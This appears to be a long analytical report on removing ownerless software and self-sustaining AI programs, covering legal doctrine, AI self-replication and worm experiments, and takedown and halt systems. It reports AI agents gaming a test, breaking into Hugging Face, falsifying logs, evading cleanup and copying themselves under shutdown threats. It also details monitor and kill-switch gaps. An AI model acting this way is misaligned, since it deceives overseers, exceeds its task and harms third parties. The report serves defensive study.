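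The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. In an explanation quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the department cited "novel legal and policy issues" and presented the decision as a matter of discretion. Government lawyers argued in the U.S. Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court that the case was moot. If the judge had agreed, the department could have tried to reimpose the sanctions later. Instead, he declared the sanctions unlawful in April and permanently barred the department from enforcing them, as Keely reported in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2025).

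### Prosecuting the developers

The people who wrote Tornado Cash were easier to take legal action against than the program. The lawyers Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025) write in *A Whirlwind of Change* that neither the ruling nor the delisting directly affected the criminal cases against the developers.

In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering, which prosecutors put at $1.2 billion, and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The court found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that deposits came from crime, as translated in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. He has appealed. At a preliminary hearing, his lawyers demanded details of the tracing software behind the prosecution's evidence, according to L0la L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal*.

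In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The third founder, Roman Semenov, was never arrested.

Prosecutors have an easier time when a person runs the service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated an older service called Bitcoin Fog. The main dispute was whether investigators had connected him to the service. In the Tornado Cash cases, the developers were known, and the dispute was over how far they were responsible for a program they no longer fully controlled. Punishing them may discourage others from building something similar, but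 it doesn't affect the contracts, which still accept deposits.

### Suing the thing itself

Courts have a much older way of dealing with property whose owner is missing or out of reach: the in rem action, in which the property itself is the defendant. The method became important in shipping, because a foreign ship might sail before anyone could find its owner. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, although the owners knew nothing about the attacks. In 1924 the court ruled in *United States v. Ninety-Five Barrels (More or Less) Alleged Apple Cider Vinegar*, under a food law that let judges condemn mislabeled goods and have them destroyed.

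Like prosecutors, trademark owners can bring such a case over a domain name. Since 1999, an owner who can't find the person behind an infringing domain name has been able to sue the name itself in the district where its registry is. The court can then cancel or transfer the name.

Modern forfeiture law gives owners more protection than the *Malek Adhel*'s owners had. In most federal cases the government has to show that the property was probably connected to a crime, and an innocent owner can get it back. If nobody claims the property after public notice, the government wins by default. The lack of an owner would therefore not prevent the forfeiture of a program, and might make the case quicker.

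The main limit is that the court must have control of the property. It can take a server or a domain name, but a program may exist as a thousand separate copies in different places. A judgment against the copy on a server in Virginia would do nothing about the copy in Brazil. Cryptocurrency causes a similar problem, because a judge can declare that a program's bitcoin belongs to the government, but the government can't move it without the private key.

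### Abating a nuisance

Public nuisance law is in some ways a better fit, because its purpose is to remove a danger, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Officials can order an owner to remove the danger or, if necessary, remove it themselves. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to destroy poultry it believed was rotten without holding a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would be liable if the food had been fit to eat.

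*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is an even closer parallel to the case of an infected computer. Cedar trees in Virginia carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple orchards. A state law let an official order the trees cut down, and the Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to pay for them. The cedars' owners had done nothing wrong, and the same is true of most people whose infected routers are used in attacks.

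These cases would support quickly deleting a dangerous program from machines whose owners are innocent. They give weaker support for doing so remotely and in secret, because an inspector could see a diseased cedar and its owner knew who had ordered it felled. The cases also don't settle the Fourth Amendment dispute over whether cleaning a computer is a search. The right to sue afterwards is of little use to an owner who never learns that officials accessed the computer.

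### Serving papers on nobody in particular

The Supreme Court held in 1950 that notice of a lawsuit must be "reasonably calculated" to reach the people affected. Judges have interpreted that flexibly, in Microsoft's botnet cases and elsewhere. In 2022 a New York court let a hacked cryptocurrency exchange, LCX, notify the unknown thieves by sending the account that held the stolen money a token with a link to the court papers.

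The most relevant case involved the Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform. Its founders had transferred control to token holders in 2021, and one of them had said this would protect the platform from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, another US market regulator, sued the DAO in 2022. It served the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in the DAO's online forum. The judge accepted this as valid service and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people acting together. Nobody appeared to defend it, so in June 2023 he entered a default judgment with a $643,542 penalty and ordered the website taken down.

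A court can find a defendant in an organization that was set up to have none, as long as people still make its decisions. The token holders could read the forum and vote. If a program made all the decisions, a judge could still accept a message in its chat box as notice, but only as a formality. The people who need notice are those whose machines, money or services the order would affect.

In the English case *Jones v Persons Unknown*, a court gave a judgment against unidentified fraudsters that took 98.2 bitcoin from Kyrrex, an exchange that was never a party to the case. The Court of Appeal recently set the judgment aside, according to Brooke Law Group (2026), the exchange's lawyers.

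### Remedies designed for people

Even when a court has jurisdiction and has given notice, it must choose an order that would change what the program does. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey examine this problem in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), where "robot" includes software. Courts mostly rely on people wanting to keep their money, stay out of prison and avoid disgrace. A robot has no such motives unless somebody builds them in. It might treat a fine as one more cost and keep breaking the law whenever that was profitable.

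Lemley and Casey tell a story about a drone that engineers were training to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back. The engineers thought of the shutdown as a failure, but the drone learned that leaving got it back near the middle, so when it was near the edge, it started flying out as a shortcut.

Injunctions are also harder to apply to a robot than to a company. A judge can tell a company not to discriminate and leave the details to its managers. With a robot, somebody has to turn the order into code or new training, which may have side effects. For example, a self-driving car programmed never to hit a pedestrian could satisfy that rule by never moving. The judge also can't threaten a robot with jail for contempt, so in practice the order has to go to a person who controls it.

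Courts might then order the robot shut down for good, which Lemley and Casey call the "robot death penalty". They are wary of it because they think people will want to punish a machine that has killed someone, much as they want a dangerous dog put down, even if the machine is safer than the human it replaced. Scrapping a self-driving car system after one death could lead to more deaths if human drivers are more dangerous.

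That objection is strong for useful products whose owners can repair them, but much weaker for a program that steals computing power and that nobody can correct. Regulators have already imposed a similar penalty on AI models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had the only copies that mattered, and it complied because, as a company, it had something to lose.

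### Companies run by software

Some legal scholars think a program could become its own owner. Shawn Bayern set out a method in articles published in 2014 and 2015, using the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
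3. The person transfers money and property to the company and then resigns, leaving it with no members.

A program that controls an LLC can, through it, own property, hire people and sue. Many state laws dissolve an LLC after about 90 days without members. Bayern argued that a well-drafted operating agreement could avoid this, or that two such LLCs could own each other so that each has a member.

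Lynn LoPucki took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and was more alarmed by it. Punishment can't deter such a company, because there is nobody in it to put in prison. LoPucki also doubted that legislators would close the gap, because American states compete for registration fees, and a company registered in the most permissive state can do business in all the others.

Matthew Scherer, one of the main critics, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern was stretching the statutes. Legislators allowed a short period without members so that a company could survive the death of its last owner, and a judge would be unlikely to let someone use that to free a company from human control. His prediction seems right, because judges tend to be unimpressed by schemes that follow the letter of a law to a result nobody intended, as the judge in the Ooki DAO case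 was by its founders' scheme.

LoPucki's point about competition has held up better. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that lets a DAO register as an LLC and be "algorithmically managed". But such a company can register only if somebody can update its smart contracts, so the immutable part of Tornado Cash would not have qualified.

Schnader (2019), in *Mal-Who?*, worries about the harder case of a malicious AI program that runs on scattered servers and that nobody can trace to a person or country. He asks which court would have jurisdiction over it, since its servers, data and creators may all be in different places. He proposes creating a registry of AI systems, requiring human control over any company that an AI program runs, and letting every country act against such malicious programs, as countries already can against pirates.

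A rogue program would probably gain little from having a company, apart from easier access to banks. A state can dissolve a registered company, which also has a name, an official address for legal papers and usually an account that a court can freeze. A court would have none of these to work with if a program rented servers under stolen identities, so the unregistered program is the more serious problem.

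### When there is nobody to order

A court can't command a program, so addressing an order to one achieves little. But it can give orders to registries and hosting firms, as in the botnet cases, and to exchanges that hold the program's money. It can also declare the program's property forfeited or authorize officials to delete a copy. It can do all of this even if no defendant appears.

Each of them does need someone within the court's reach who can carry it out. Tornado Cash's pool contracts had no such person. Only the thousands of people who run Ethereum could have stopped the contracts, by acting together as they had in 2016, and they didn't. For an ownerless AI program that runs on ordinary machines, finding a defendant would be less of a legal difficulty than getting enough orders, in enough countries, to cover every machine with a copy.

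## How close are AI programs to surviving and spreading on their own?

As of early December 2026, nobody has confirmed a case of an AI program surviving and spreading on its own outside a test. In experiments this year, though, AI agents have broken into computers, started copies of AI models on them and had those copies attack the next machine. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's servers.

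To sustain itself, a program has to get computing power, copy itself and start the copy, pay for what it uses or steal it, and avoid being removed. Something also has to prompt it to do this, either its own inclination or a person's instruction. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and some are much more advanced than others.

### Breaking in and starting a copy

The clearest measurements come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a single instruction to break into a particular server, find its login details and set up a full copy of an AI model there. A full copy includes the model weights, the software that runs the model, and the "harness", a program that lets the model issue commands to a computer. An attempt counted as a success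 if the new copy answered questions. In earlier replication experiments, the agent didn't have to break in because it already had access to the second machine.

| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
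| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight (anyone can download them), copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model instead, because they can't access their own weights, which stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. If refusals count as failures, the success rate drops to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and 15% for GPT-5.4. But refusals depended a lot on how the researchers worded the request, and people who have an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

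Breaking in was usually easier than copying and installing the model. Claude Opus 4 got full control of the server in all 36 attempts, but it copied the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Installing a large model is ordinary engineering work, and models have improved quickly at it. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, succeeded in 81% of the attempts it didn't refuse. Both companies have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

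The test made breaking in easy. Each server had one simple security hole, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder would find them. Each server also had graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run the model, which most servers lack. The agent knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet would be the main obstacle for a real program, and they didn't test that.

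The researchers tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different security hole each time. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, although the researchers had set up each machine to point to the next target. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though the later servers also had different security holes.

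These rates give a rough idea of whether the copies would multiply. Their number grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If a fraction p of attempts succeeds, each copy has to make more than 1/p attempts, which means 12 attempts at a success rate of 9% but only two at 81%. Air and colleagues put the time per replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so 12 attempts in a row would take 6 to 12 hours. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to notice an intruder. Even a program that succeeds only 9% of the time could therefore multiply if it kept finding servers as weak as these, which is a big assumption.

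### A worm that uses the machines it captures

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested how an AI worm would spread through a whole network. Working mainly at the University of Toronto, they built an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and smart devices, and gave each machine common security weaknesses. They released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without human help.

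On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Its copies made further copies for about five generations, and seven at most.

The worm didn't need a GPU in every machine. When it captured a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed an open-weight model there. On other machines, it installed only the agent software, which sent prompts to a model on a captured GPU machine and acted on the responses. Even a smart device far too weak to run the model could therefore attack its neighbors, and each new infection cost the attacker nothing. The copies on weak devices presumably couldn't do much if they lost contact with every GPU machine.

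Unlike a traditional worm, this one could develop break-in methods that weren't built into it. The vulnerabilities Guan and colleagues tested included three that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm read the public security notices while it was running and worked out how to exploit all three. Patching would still protect a machine, but owners might have only days to do it, and many owners took far longer to install the patch against Conficker.

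The worm had a lot of human help. Guan and colleagues wrote an elaborate harness that divided an attack into stages, recorded what the worm had found and supplied technical guidance when the model needed it. They argue that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked specialist knowledge, which a harness can provide. Somebody has to build the harness, but they only have to do it once.

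Guan and colleagues held the worm back by giving it no means of hiding and building in controls to contain it. A criminal could add a means of hiding and leave out the controls. Even so, the 62% figure is weak evidence of how far such a worm would spread in a real company, where many machines might have no weakness it could use.

### Paying or stealing its way

A model that fits on one data-center GPU is fairly cheap to run. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1–2 an hour, or roughly $9,000–18,000 a year for each copy. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) argues that AI programs are very unlikely to spread by themselves in the near future, but accepts that an agent might earn this much through freelance work or "bug bounties", which companies pay to people who report security holes. A single bounty can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. Ransomware could bring in far more, as Rohlf puts the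 average payment in 2024 at about $5 million.

Neither the Palisade nor the Toronto experiment required an agent to earn money and rent a server with it. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of a risk report on agents inside the large AI companies, says there was no evidence of agents funding themselves. The evidence of agents stealing computing power is much stronger, and a program that can steal enough of it doesn't need money.

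Some agents may be able to use someone else's model instead of copying the weights and finding a GPU. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for language models left exposed online and hijacked them for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. An agent that does this depends on the owner not noticing, because the owner can switch the model off.

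### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a specified security hole in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

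The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in less than a week. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

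The attack began as an attempt to cheat on the test. Its developers had not intended any of the tasks to be impossible, but 30–40% of them were. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

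According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents started with Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, then found security holes in Hugging Face's systems. On July 11 they ran their first command on one of its production servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

The attack stopped in stages:

1. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all of the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them.
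2. On July 13, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. It announced the break-in three days later, apparently without knowing who was behind it.
3. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. The next day OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face break-in and stopped the tests.
4. By July 23, OpenAI had reported the whole family of internal models shut down and had locked up their weights. On July 29 it found one more version and shut that down too.

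This is a long way from a program surviving on its own. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the agents put a small script on Hugging Face's servers to regularly fetch their commands and send back the results. In effect, this was a botnet run by AI agents instead of a human. Hugging Face could cut the agents off from its machines, and OpenAI could stop the agents themselves by ending a test.

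Even with that advantage, OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find the last version of a model it owned. It had also missed earlier chances. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

METR's account has some weaknesses. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period up to July 13, so it doesn't cover the later attacks on OpenAI. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

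### Avoiding removal

Neither Air and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues measured how long a program could survive while people tried to remove it. The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's agents, which had found other places to communicate months before the Hugging Face break-in.

One of those places was a small German-language wiki for programmers. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 that relays a Reuters investigation, says researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. When the site's administrators started deleting the pages in June, agents made backup pages that the cleanup would reach last and left notes saying where to find them. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found such activity on at least 12 more websites.

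The agents were protecting their messages, and deleting a wiki page didn't stop any agent from running, so the article overstates what happened when it calls this "finding a way to stay alive". But saved messages can make a shutdown less effective, because new agents can use them to continue the work of agents that are no longer running. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the server on which the agents had been communicating, which erased their messages. Two days later, new agents had a message board running again. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

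The agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All were small tests and fairly obvious. The agents' written reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky but could easily have tried harder.

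A program that copies whole models is hard to hide completely, because it has to move huge files and keep GPUs busy. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. At a company that works with AI, however, large transfers and busy GPUs are normal. Air and colleagues also found that the agents transferred the files and set up the copies in different ways, so defenders couldn't recognize them by a single pattern.

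### Would a program try to spread?

In both the Palisade and the Toronto experiments, people told the AI to spread. Studies of whether models would choose to spread have usually given them a reason to. Xudong Pan of Fudan University found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested models under repeated threats of termination. These tests show that some models will copy themselves to avoid a shutdown when a prompt suggests the idea, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

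According to Air and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025. The success rate of models it asked to try had risen from 5% to 60% over the previous two years.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident don't appear to have been trying to preserve themselves either. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing the test, and several of those ended their own runs early. They kept going because of a test score and, it seems, a readiness to help one another. But that was enough for hundreds of agents to spend days on something they recognized as outside their task. An agent with a goal that takes months would have a practical reason to keep itself running, even if nobody had trained it to care about survival.

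The inclination to spread is also the easiest part for a person to supply. A criminal who wants an AI worm can instruct a program to spread, as the researchers did. The worm might then keep running after the criminal abandons it, as PlugX did.

### Has it happened outside a test?

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates several things that news reports often call "rogue AI". Agents have broken out of the environments meant to contain them and broken into other people's systems. In a full escape, the AI would keep running somewhere its developers couldn't reach. Sourbut wrote in October that full escape was still hypothetical, and no confirmed case has come to light since.

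The agent that hijacked exposed language models comes closest to surviving and spreading on its own, because it operated on the open internet and took computing power from strangers. But cryptocurrency mining is an ordinary criminal business in which somebody normally collects the money, so a person may have been running the agent. Hijacking a model also doesn't create a new copy of the agent. No case of a self-sustaining AI program has been confirmed, but that is only moderately reassuring, because a program that hid well might not have been noticed yet.

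Cotra is more worried about a program that stays inside the company that developed it. In late August she predicted that leading AI agents would probably be able, within six months, to keep an unauthorized operation running inside an AI company. Such a program would use the company's GPUs and electricity, so it wouldn't need to capture servers or earn money. It would also be easier to shut down once found, because it would run only on that company's machines. She was predicting what agents could do, and the incident is only indirect evidence that they would do it.

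### The sceptical case, two years on

In October 2024 Rohlf called the likelihood of AI programs replicating on their own "extremely low in the short to medium term". His essay gives several reasons, and the 2026 results affect them differently.

Language models need powerful GPUs, which is still a serious obstacle to their spread. Older worms could run on almost anything. Mirai, for example, could run on nearly any cheap camera. The Toronto worm reduced the obstacle by letting weak devices share a captured GPU, and capable models now fit on a single GPU. But Air and colleagues accept that only a small share of servers on the internet have a suitable one.

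Rohlf's objection about cost was that an agent's ordinary earnings wouldn't pay for training new models, not that a lack of money would stop it from running. A program can spread without training a new model, so the objection was limited.

Large worm outbreaks became rarer as owners patched faster, defenders got better at responding and computers became less alike. Differences between computers protect less against an AI worm, since the Toronto worm attacked Linux, Windows and smart devices by different methods. Faster patching and better responses still protect against one.

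**Visibility.** An attacker usually can't study a distant system closely enough to find its hidden flaws, so Rohlf expected agents to have much more trouble with other people's systems than with their own test environment. The Palisade and Toronto experiments don't show whether he was right, because the researchers planted the weaknesses. The Hugging Face break-in largely does, since the agents found and used flaws in a real company's systems from outside. But exposed passwords helped them, which fits Rohlf's observation that human attackers also prefer simpler methods.

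Rohlf also wrote that no existing model had the "sophisticated, real-time exploitation capabilities" it would need. That was a reasonable claim in 2024, but it is no longer true. He expects the same abilities to help defenders more than attackers, but these results cannot show whether he is right.

The strongest reason to doubt that an AI program could do this now is that the necessary abilities have appeared in different programs. The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly used an internal OpenAI model and ran on a large company's hardware. A program with only a few stolen GPUs couldn't run anything like that. The models known to have copied themselves are much smaller, and they did it on servers that researchers had made easy to enter. Smaller models may soon catch up, though. In the Palisade test, Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, did as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI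 had released only two months before the results came out.

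## Which takedown methods would work against a self-sustaining AI program?

Nobody has yet had to remove a self-sustaining AI program, so the best guide is what each botnet takedown method depends on. Arrests, domain seizures, sinkholes and stop commands mostly act on the link between an operator and the infected machines, and a program that made its own decisions would have no such link. Patching, cutting off hosting and freezing funds could still work because they act on the machines a program uses and the money it spends, but how well they worked would depend a lot on where the copies were running.

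### Methods that rely on an operator

Arrests work best when one person runs a botnet, as Levashov ran Kelihos. If somebody released an AI program and then lost control of it, police could still arrest that person and might learn how the program worked, but its copies would keep running.

Seizing control servers and domain names would usually leave every copy active, because copies that chose their own actions wouldn't need orders. The exception is a program whose copies depend on shared machines. In the Toronto worm experiment, copies on weaker devices relied on captured GPU machines. Shutting down one of those machines would disable every copy that relied on it, until it found another.

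If copies of an AI program had no control channel, and so no fixed address to contact, a sinkhole would have nothing to redirect. Defenders would also lose the list of infected addresses that a sinkhole gives them, which may be the more serious loss. They would have to search for copies network by network, or watch unused internet addresses for break-in attempts, as Mohammed and colleagues did for Mozi. They would have trouble telling whether they had removed half the copies or nearly all of them.

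A stop command works only if the program accepts one, as Coreflood did and Conficker didn't. An AI program might not have one built in. If it runs on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the company that trained the model couldn't add one later, because the copy runs without contacting the company.

### Methods that act on machines and money

Patching works without the cooperation of the program or an operator. It protects machines that the program hasn't reached yet, even if nobody knows which ones it will attack next. But it doesn't remove a copy already on a machine, and it has no effect on a server that the program rents as an ordinary customer. Patching would also have to be fast if the program, like the Toronto worm, could learn about new security holes from public notices. Automatic updates might be fast enough for the devices that get them.

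Cutting off hosting would in one respect do more against an AI program than against a botnet, because shutting down a server that held the program would remove a working copy. But defenders would have to get every server with a copy shut down, whereas a botnet has only a few control servers, and some "bulletproof" hosts would ignore their requests.

Freezing funds works slowly, and only against a program that pays for its computing power rather than stealing it. At the $1–2 an hour that Air and colleagues estimate for one copy, $1,000 already paid to a cloud company would keep the copy running for three to six weeks, so the host would also need to close the account. An exchange can freeze cryptocurrency it holds for a customer, but nobody can freeze coins whose private key only the program has.

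### Four places the copies could be

The same program could be easy or nearly impossible to remove, depending on who owns the computers.

| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | What works best | What would delay defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's own computers | The developer | Refusing to run the model | Noticing the problem and deciding to act |
| Rented cloud machines | Cloud companies | Closing accounts and freezing funds | Telling copies apart from ordinary customers |
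| Hijacked data-center hardware | The owners' technical staff | Wiping and patching machines | Noticing unusual activity on busy machines |
| Many private computers | Thousands of separate owners | Automatic updates | Reaching the owners and getting them to act |

### OpenAI's halt system

Shutting down an AI program can be slow even on its developer's own computers. On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and reached the internet. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would halt any suspicious process unless somebody cleared the alert within 30 minutes, according to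 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power OpenAI's research needed.

In November the company announced a replacement. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model jobs across its research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site behind 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

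1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on how serious it is.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software refuses.

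The 35 seconds come from temporarily stored permissions, which take time to expire. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

This is a good design because an agent can't take another step without output from its model, so nobody has to find the agent's files or work out what it is doing. The design would also have cut off the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running at OpenAI.

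But the 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, and in July OpenAI took a day after the alert to make that decision. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own machines, and so far only its most advanced research models, though the company is extending it to other research jobs. OpenAI says its public services already have their own ways to take a model offline. If somebody stole the weights and ran them elsewhere, that copy would not need Control Room's permission to run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore lists other safeguards, including closed test environments meant to keep models from getting out.

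### Copies on other people's computers

On rented cloud machines, defenders would have several methods that reinforce one another. The cloud company owns the hardware, so it can suspend a machine without accessing anyone else's computer. It also has billing records, and it could keep the disk and look for traces of other copies. But it might shut down lawful customers by mistake, because renting a GPU to run a language model is common. Microsoft's action against No-IP shows that many lawful users can lose service when nobody consults the intermediary first.

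Hijacked data-center machines have professional administrators who can wipe them, as did most of the computers that the Morris worm infected. But people noticed the Morris worm because it crashed computers, and an AI program that used only spare capacity could go unnoticed for longer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting the program down as "relatively technically straightforward" once defenders know which data centers are affected. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development.

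They are much less confident about a program that has spread to many personal computers, and say it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down. Internet providers would have to identify the owners and warn them, and Conficker suggests that many would ignore the warnings. Most home computers can't run a capable model, which would give defenders an advantage they didn't have against Conficker. If the weaker machines depended on a smaller number with powerful GPUs, defenders could deal with the powerful ones first. That advantage will shrink if good models keep getting smaller.

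### Can removal keep up with copying?

Suppose there are N₀ copies at the start, copies make new copies at a rate r, and defenders remove them at a rate c. After t weeks the number of copies is

N(t) = N₀·e^((r − c)t)

The program spreads if its copying rate, r, is larger than the removal rate, c, and dies out if c is larger. Nobody knows what r would be on the open internet. If the program doubled its copies every week, r would be ln 2, or about 0.69 a week. That is about 77 times the rate at which Conficker infections disappeared, which was 0.009 a week. Defenders would have to remove half of all the copies every week to keep the number from rising.

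A single big operation would buy surprisingly little time. If defenders removed a share of the copies once and then did nothing, the number would recover as follows:

| Share removed once | Recovery time if copies double weekly | Recovery time if copies double every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 weeks | 13.3 weeks |
| 95% | 4.3 weeks | 17.3 weeks |
| 99% | 6.6 weeks | 26.6 weeks |
| 99.9% | 10.0 weeks | 39.9 weeks |

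If the program's copies double every week, one missed copy becomes a million in about 20 weeks. Defenders who start four weeks late face 16 times as many copies, and have to remove 94% of them to get back to the earlier number. The larger strikes in Operation Endgame came six to twelve months apart, which would be far too slow against a program growing at this rate.

Steady removal works better. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to notice an intruder. If owners deleted each copy as soon as they noticed it, c would be about 0.49 a week. The number of copies would still grow, but it would double only every 3.3 weeks, so one copy would take about 66 weeks to become a million.

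The formula describes averages, so a single missed copy may still die out by chance. If copying and removal happen at random, the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually die out is c/r, which here is 70%. With ten missed copies, the chance that all ten and their descendants die out is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Cutting the number of missed copies from a thousand to fifty therefore hardly changes the chance of eliminating the program for good, while cutting it from ten to one raises that chance from about 3% to 70%.

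Real growth would slow down well before a million copies, for several reasons:

- **Hardware.** Only some machines can run the model. If there are K suitable machines and growth slows in proportion as the program fills them, the number of copies levels off at K(1 − c/r). With the rates above, that is 30% of K.
- **Cost.** A million rented copies would cost $1–2 million an hour, so a program that paid its way would need an enormous income.
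- **Patching.** Each patched machine is one fewer for the program to enter, which lowers K and makes new targets harder to find.

Weekly doubling could be an overestimate or an underestimate. Copying was far faster in the Palisade experiment, but the agents didn't have to look for their targets.

### RAND's three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, considers what the United States could do if a program had already spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers three options that the country might carry out quickly and without waiting for others. It does not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, or efforts to deter or persuade the AI.

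The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. For this to be a sensible choice, Vermeer argues, four things would have to be true:

- **The pulse would have to destroy the right equipment.** At its strongest it could induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centers may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.
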